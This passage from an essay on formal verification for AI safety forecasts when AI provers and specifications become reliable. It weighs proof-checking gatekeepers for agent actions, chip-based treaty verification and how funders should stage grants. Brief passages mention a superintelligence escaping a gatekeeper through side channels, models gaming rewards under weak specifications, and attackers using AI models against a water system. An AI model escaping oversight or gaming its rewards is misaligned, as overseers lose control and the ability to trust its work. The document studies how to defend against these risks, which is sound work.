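The trend is much weaker evidence about writing specifications. METR's older tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. The November update added tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation resembles writing a specification because both require deciding what should count as success.

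A 50% success rate is also more useful for proofs than for specifications. If an AI succeeds on half its independent attempts at a proof, ten attempts will produce at least one valid proof 99.9% of the time, and the kernel will identify it. Ten attempts at a specification would produce about five good ones and five bad, with no kernel to tell them apart. Until there is a reliable way to separate them, a longer time horizon is not a good reason to expect AI-written specifications sooner than 2031.

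## Which safety plans depend on the date and how to hedge them

A delay in formalization would ruin some safety plans and hardly affect others, because the plans rely on different uses of proofs. The table lists five plans, the uses of proofs each one needs, and the median dates estimated above. The first date is when the technology becomes reliable enough, and the date in brackets is when users or regulators outside the project accept it.

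| Plan | Use it needs | Median date | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeepers for AI actions | Security components with reviewed specifications | mid-2028 (2031) | Before agents take high-stakes actions without human approval |
| The same, for physical equipment | Physical systems with a world model | 2033 (2038) | The same |
| Hardening critical software | No-crash properties, then security components | mid-2027 (2028), then mid-2028 (2031) | Now |
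| Proofs attached to AI-written code | AI-written specifications with spot checks | 2031 (2035) | Now, and more each year |
| Alignment theory | None for theorems, but frontier model behaviour for guarantees about a real AI | Available now, but 2050 for guarantees | Before developers train the systems concerned |
| Hardware for international agreements | Security components and physical systems | mid-2028 (2031) and 2033 (2038) | Years before an agreement takes effect |

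A developer that puts a gatekeeper around its own AI can plan around the earlier dates, while governments that have to trust each other's chips need to plan around the later ones.

### Proofs before actions

A gatekeeper lets an AI agent act only when a proof shows that the action is allowed. The essay *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* describes an AI that can affect the world only through code it has proved correct against a specification its overseers wrote. The author bets that AI will become superhuman at writing proofs before it can cause a catastrophe.

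*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this to single calls, such as a request to a payment service. The agent must prove that the call respects an agreed contract, and the call runs only if a checker called the Airlock verifies the proof. Suppose several agents share a budget that the contract limits to £1,000 a day, and they have spent £700. An agent that wants to pay £200 can prove that 700 + 200 ≤ 1,000. But if another agent spends £150 before the payment goes through, the total will reach £1,050, so the proof has to cover every change the contract permits in the meantime. If the contract lets the others spend at most £100 in that time, the total cannot exceed £1,000 and the payment can go ahead.

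*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a version that protects privacy. The agent attaches a short certificate to its action, and the verifier can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation or seeing all the agent's private data.

Any such gatekeeper will block some safe actions. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents this limit as a theorem about gatekeeping AI agents. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and crash if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper that can't settle the conjecture has to reject the program. This limit matters little in practice, because an agent can usually choose another program that is easier to prove safe.

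The frequency of ordinary failures matters more. If an agent can prove 80% of the safe actions it wants to take, and a task needs ten of them, it completes the task without a blocked step only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 99% per action, it succeeds 90% of the time. Gatekeepers therefore need more reliable proof search than the 80% threshold used for the dates above, and they need proofs in seconds rather than months. Proofs about single payments are probably easy enough for that already.

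If gatekeepers arrive early, operators can give agents more freedom wherever a good specification exists. If they arrive late, operators can keep requiring human approval for dangerous actions, although competitors may not wait. If they never work for physical equipment, operators can still limit agents to a short list of permitted commands. Even a perfect gatekeeper leaves side channels, such as timing that leaks information. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* predicts that a superintelligence could escape through one, and so treats proofs as one layer of defence among several.

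### Software already under attack

Hardening critical software has the most urgent deadline. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the verification company Galois, reports that Mozilla used AI to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers have similar tools, and some used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the water system of Monterrey, Mexico, which serves more than five million people.

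No-crash proofs are the nearest of the five uses, and they address a large part of the problem. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs. Such proofs would not prevent other failures. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes four breaches from a single week. In each, the code did what its programmers had written. At one company, any user could read any other user's project. At another, attackers compromised an outside verifier, causing a $292 million loss. Proofs would have prevented these breaches only if somebody had thought to specify the permissions and how far to trust outsiders.

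Size limits what full correctness proofs can cover. The cyber resilience essay uses the few available data to estimate that the effort grows with the square of the amount of code. Taking seL4 as 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, a program of *n* lines needs about

20 × (*n*/10,000)² / *k* person-years,

where *k* is the speed-up from AI. The table applies this formula to the essay's five candidates for verification and to Linux.

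| Software | Lines | Person-years if *k* = 10 | Person-years if *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker, which runs Amazon's virtual machines | 50,000 | 50 | 5 |
| zlib, for compression | 55,000 | 61 | 6 |
| libcurl, for transferring data | 149,000 | 444 | 44 |
| KVM, which runs virtual machines on Linux | 150,000 | 450 | 45 |
| SQLite, a database | 156,000 | 487 | 49 |
| Linux | 40 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

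The essay's most plausible estimate was a speed-up of 3 to 10 times over the next few years. The xv6 proof suggests that this was too cautious. The formula gives about nine person-years for a program of that size without AI, but the work took about half a person-year, although its theorem was weaker than seL4's. The square law comes from human projects and may not hold for large teams of agents.

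If proofs become available early, defenders can start by verifying the most widely used software libraries. Defenders will have to rely on patches and safer programming languages in the meantime if proofs come late, so postponing these measures until then would leave systems exposed.

### Proofs instead of code review

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* recommends making AI prove its code correct, so that people spend their effort on specifications instead of programming. Kleppmann explains that for most software, proofs have cost more than the bugs they would prevent, partly because users bear much of the cost of the bugs. Cheaper proofs make verification more worthwhile, but companies may still underinvest in it because their users carry the risk.

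This plan needs AI-written specifications, because people cannot closely review a specification for every program that AI writes. That puts the median date at 2031. The workshop report *Beyond Code* (CRA, 2026) found that meaning gets lost when AI turns ambiguous natural language into code, and the same can happen when AI writes a specification.

If AI learns to write reliable specifications early, reviewers can read a sample of specifications instead of code. If this happens late, the danger is greatest for a company that has already dismissed its reviewers, because it would have proofs of the wrong properties and nobody to notice. If AI never becomes good enough at writing specifications, proofs can still rule out crashes.

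*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* warns that the requirements for old software may be recorded only in emails, bug reports and tweets, so an agent that writes a verified replacement would miss some of them. In a reply, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala argues that recovering old specifications will matter less in the long run, because AI can redesign larger systems around simpler goals. For example, it could redesign a whole nuclear power plant to produce electricity safely, rather than replace one of the plant's controllers.

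That would remove the need to understand the old controller, but proving the new plant safe would require a world model, which probably won't be reliable until the 2030s. Until then, somebody has to find out what the old software does. Another commenter points out that some boundaries are easy to specify even when the software inside them is not. One example is the rule that no program in a sandbox may write to a file outside it.

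### Theorems about alignment

Theoretical alignment researchers try to prove facts about AI systems in general, such as the conditions under which an agent would not resist being switched off. They can use AI provers today because their results are mathematical theorems.

The definitions are the main risk. Suppose researchers prove that any agent meeting five conditions will accept being switched off. If no agent can meet all five, the theorem is true but useless. Researchers can guard against this with little effort by requiring the prover to construct an agent that meets the conditions before anyone relies on the theorem. They still have to judge whether the conditions describe anything like a real AI.

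Guarantees about a particular frontier model may never become possible. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* treats the work of Gross and colleagues on compact proofs as close to a negative result, because the computation required grew almost with the cube of the network's width. At that rate, a network 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times as much computation. Without such guarantees, theory can still help researchers choose safer designs, but it cannot certify the finished system.

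### Chips that help verify a treaty

An international agreement on AI would need a way to detect cheating. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. One proposal is to build controls into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states add such hardware to a significant fraction of their data centre chips and use it to show that they are following the rules. Other states, rather than the hardware, would enforce the rules by retaliating against any state that failed to show compliance.

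Proofs could cover the chip's design and software, but inspectors would still have to check individual chips for tampering. Provers also cannot speed up some of the scheduled work much. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports an estimate that such hardware may take several years to develop and deploy, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some of the research must be done in sequence, so it has to start early.

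Suppose development starts in 2027 and takes four years. If every chip made after that has the hardware and the world's stock of chips doubles each year, three quarters of the stock will have it by 2033. Proofs available in 2028 would be early enough to influence the design, but proofs available in 2032 would be too late.

Negotiators who want an agreement sooner need methods that work without verified chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limits on the speed of connections between chips as relatively promising, since training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification. Using several layers lets an agreement survive if one fails.

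### Work that can go ahead without provers

Much safety work does not depend on any of these dates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, covers evaluations of AI systems, studies of their effects on society, assessments of loss-of-control risk, and secure testing facilities. All of this work can proceed with today's tools, and failures found in testing would help people write better specifications later.

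Work on physical security can also start now. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that protect AI models from theft by hostile states. The design keeps components strictly separate and uses data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. It includes some formal methods, but RAND believes it could be built today with existing technology.

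### Choosing between provers and specifications

Suppose a funder must choose between a grant for better provers and a grant for better specifications. The plan succeeds with probability *p* × *s*, where *p* is the chance that provers arrive in time and *s* is the chance that specifications are ready, currently 0.5. The first grant would raise *p* by 0.1, and the second would raise *s* by 0.2.

| Chance that provers arrive in time (*p*) | Gain from the prover grant (0.1 × 0.5) | Gain from the specification grant (0.2 × *p*) |
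|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The better choice changes at *p* = 0.25, where *p* is the chance that provers will be good enough for most security software by 2030. After the large software proofs of 2026, *p* is surely well above that, so the specification grant looks better.

The prover grant looks even worse if AI companies would do the same work anyway. If there is an 80% chance that they would, the grant's gain falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the specification grant is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.05. Companies will also get better at writing specifications, but they are less likely to find out what a hospital or a water utility needs from its software.

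Multiplying *p* by *s* assumes that success with provers and success with specifications are independent. If both depend on general progress in AI, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, provers are ready whenever specifications are, so better provers would not improve the plan's chances.

The conclusion depends most on how much the specification grant would raise *s*. If the increase were only 0.05, the prover grant would be the better choice at every *p* below 1, provided that companies would not do the work themselves. A funder should therefore run a small trial to see whether money improves specifications before spending a large sum on them.

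Standardizing the formal descriptions that proofs rely on also needs dedicated funding. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* points out that researchers have written dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of the C language and related parts of the verification process, so a proof in one framework often cannot support a proof in another. Agents can translate between frameworks, but people have to agree on which descriptions to share.

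### Small stages and written triggers

A funder who is unsure what AI companies will deliver should avoid committing all the money at once. Suppose a £10 million prover project has a 70% chance of becoming unnecessary within eight months. Committing everything now wastes £7 million on average. If the funder spends £1 million first and the other £9 million only if the project is still needed, the expected cost falls from £10 million to 1 + 0.3 × 9 = £3.7 million. Staging the money could delay the project if it turns out to be needed. ARIA was able to cancel its machine-learning track because it had staged the money in this way, though it had not set out in writing what would trigger a cancellation.

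Galois' *High Voltage* describes a good first stage. Galois and Math, Inc. are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the code in Linux that sets up a secure connection between two computers. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology is paying for the work. Both teams are attempting the same task, but with different proof assistants, Rocq and Lean. They will produce either a proof or a detailed list of what prevented one, and a funder could use either result to decide on the next stage.

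A trigger needs a measurement, and *Please measure verification burden* suggests a useful one: the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it with minimal quality checks. If an AI needs 100 tokens to write a program and 1,000 to prove it correct, the verification burden is 10. The thresholds below are examples of what a funder or company could write down in advance.

| Evidence | Response |
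|---|---|
| Publicly available models can prove four in five of the funder's test components within three months | Stop funding provers and pay for specifications and adoption |
| The verification burden is below 3 in two tests in a row | Require proofs for all new security components |
| Experts accept at least 98 of 100 AI-written specifications in two blind tests in a row | Allow spot checks instead of full review |
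| A red team breaks a verified component through a missing requirement | Review similar specifications before proving anything else from them |
| Outside teams still cannot get most proofs by the end of 2028 | Move money into safer languages and testing |

The specification trigger uses two tests because one is too easy to pass by luck. An AI that gets 95% of specifications right has a 12% chance of scoring at least 98 out of 100, but only a 1.4% chance of doing it twice. An AI that gets 99% right passes both tests about 85% of the time. Each test needs new tasks, because developers may train on the old ones.

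### Fallbacks

Memory-safe languages such as Rust are the most obvious fallback for software. Rust's compiler rejects code that breaks certain rules, and researchers have proved that these rules prevent memory errors, although nobody has verified the compiler. If memory errors cause 70% of a program's vulnerabilities and rewriting it in Rust removes 90% of those vulnerabilities, the rewrite eliminates 63% of the total without requiring a proof about the program.

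A fallback can be worth more than a better chance of success. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.5, so the plan succeeds 40% of the time, and a fallback provides half the benefit when the plan fails. The expected benefit rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Testing is also a fallback, and it is still necessary after a proof because it can reveal errors in the specification or the model.

### Published recommendations and their costs

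*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes two options for funders. The riskier one is a major effort to improve AI for verification, which might make it feasible to verify programs of over a million lines. The safer one is to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting people to use the results. AI companies are now funding much of the first option themselves, so the second looks better for a charity or a government. Verifying small programs also achieves more for the money. By the square law, verifying SQLite would take as much work as verifying eight programs the size of zlib.

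The adoption plan is essential. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but few people use it. The essay points out that miTLS's interface differs from that of OpenSSL, a popular alternative, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to use it. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* asked applicants for ARIA's cybersecurity funding to explain who would adopt their work.

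*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* advises charities against simply paying a few San Francisco companies to generate verified replacements for popular software. It recommends funding libraries of reusable specifications, training courses in several countries, engineers whom companies and cities can borrow to secure their systems, and rewards for finding bugs in verification tools. The author used an AI model to look for soundness bugs in five such tools and found them in four, including Rocq. Chlipala adds that university research groups probably train more people well for this work than all the AI safety fellowships combined.

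In *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (2026), Shafto, Ono and Kominers call for mathematical verification to become a national mission. Its cost is very uncertain. *Patching all security relevant open source software* gives a median estimate of $1.9 billion for using AI to fix most vulnerabilities in open-source software, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion. This estimate doesn't include proofs, and the author thinks it is too low even for patches because it leaves out staff, testing and project management. For comparison, the EU's Next Generation Internet programme spent about €340 million on open-source software between 2018 and 2025.

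Volunteers maintain much of this open-source software, and they have to review every patch however quickly AI writes it. Paying them to review patches and specifications may therefore do more than buying more tokens. Everyone benefits when the software is safer, but no single company has a strong reason to pay for it.

### Whether better provers also speed up AI

A common objection to funding provers is that it could make AI more dangerous. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* calls Lean attractive for reinforcement learning because a computer can check every proof. This training could make models better at reasoning and programming, and those skills could speed up AI research, bringing dangerous systems closer before the other safety work is ready.

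Dalrymple wants AI companies to train on ARIA's tools. He argues that a kernel is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A model trained this way might learn fewer ways to game its rewards, and its work would be easier to check. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on sound kernels and faithful specifications. If a specification is too weak, training rewards the model for satisfying it in useless ways.

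Supporters can also reply that one more grant would hardly speed up provers, because companies already train on formal proofs, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof. But then the grant would also hardly bring forward the safety benefits of better provers, so a funder who discounts the risk for this reason has to discount the benefit too.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to large grants for general-purpose provers and large public sets of training problems. It applies much less to reviewing the specification of a water utility's software, helping maintainers adopt a verified library, or fixing bugs in a kernel. A test of how well AI writes specifications falls in between, because developers could train on it. The funder can keep the test problems private and publish only the scores, and still use them to decide when to move the money.
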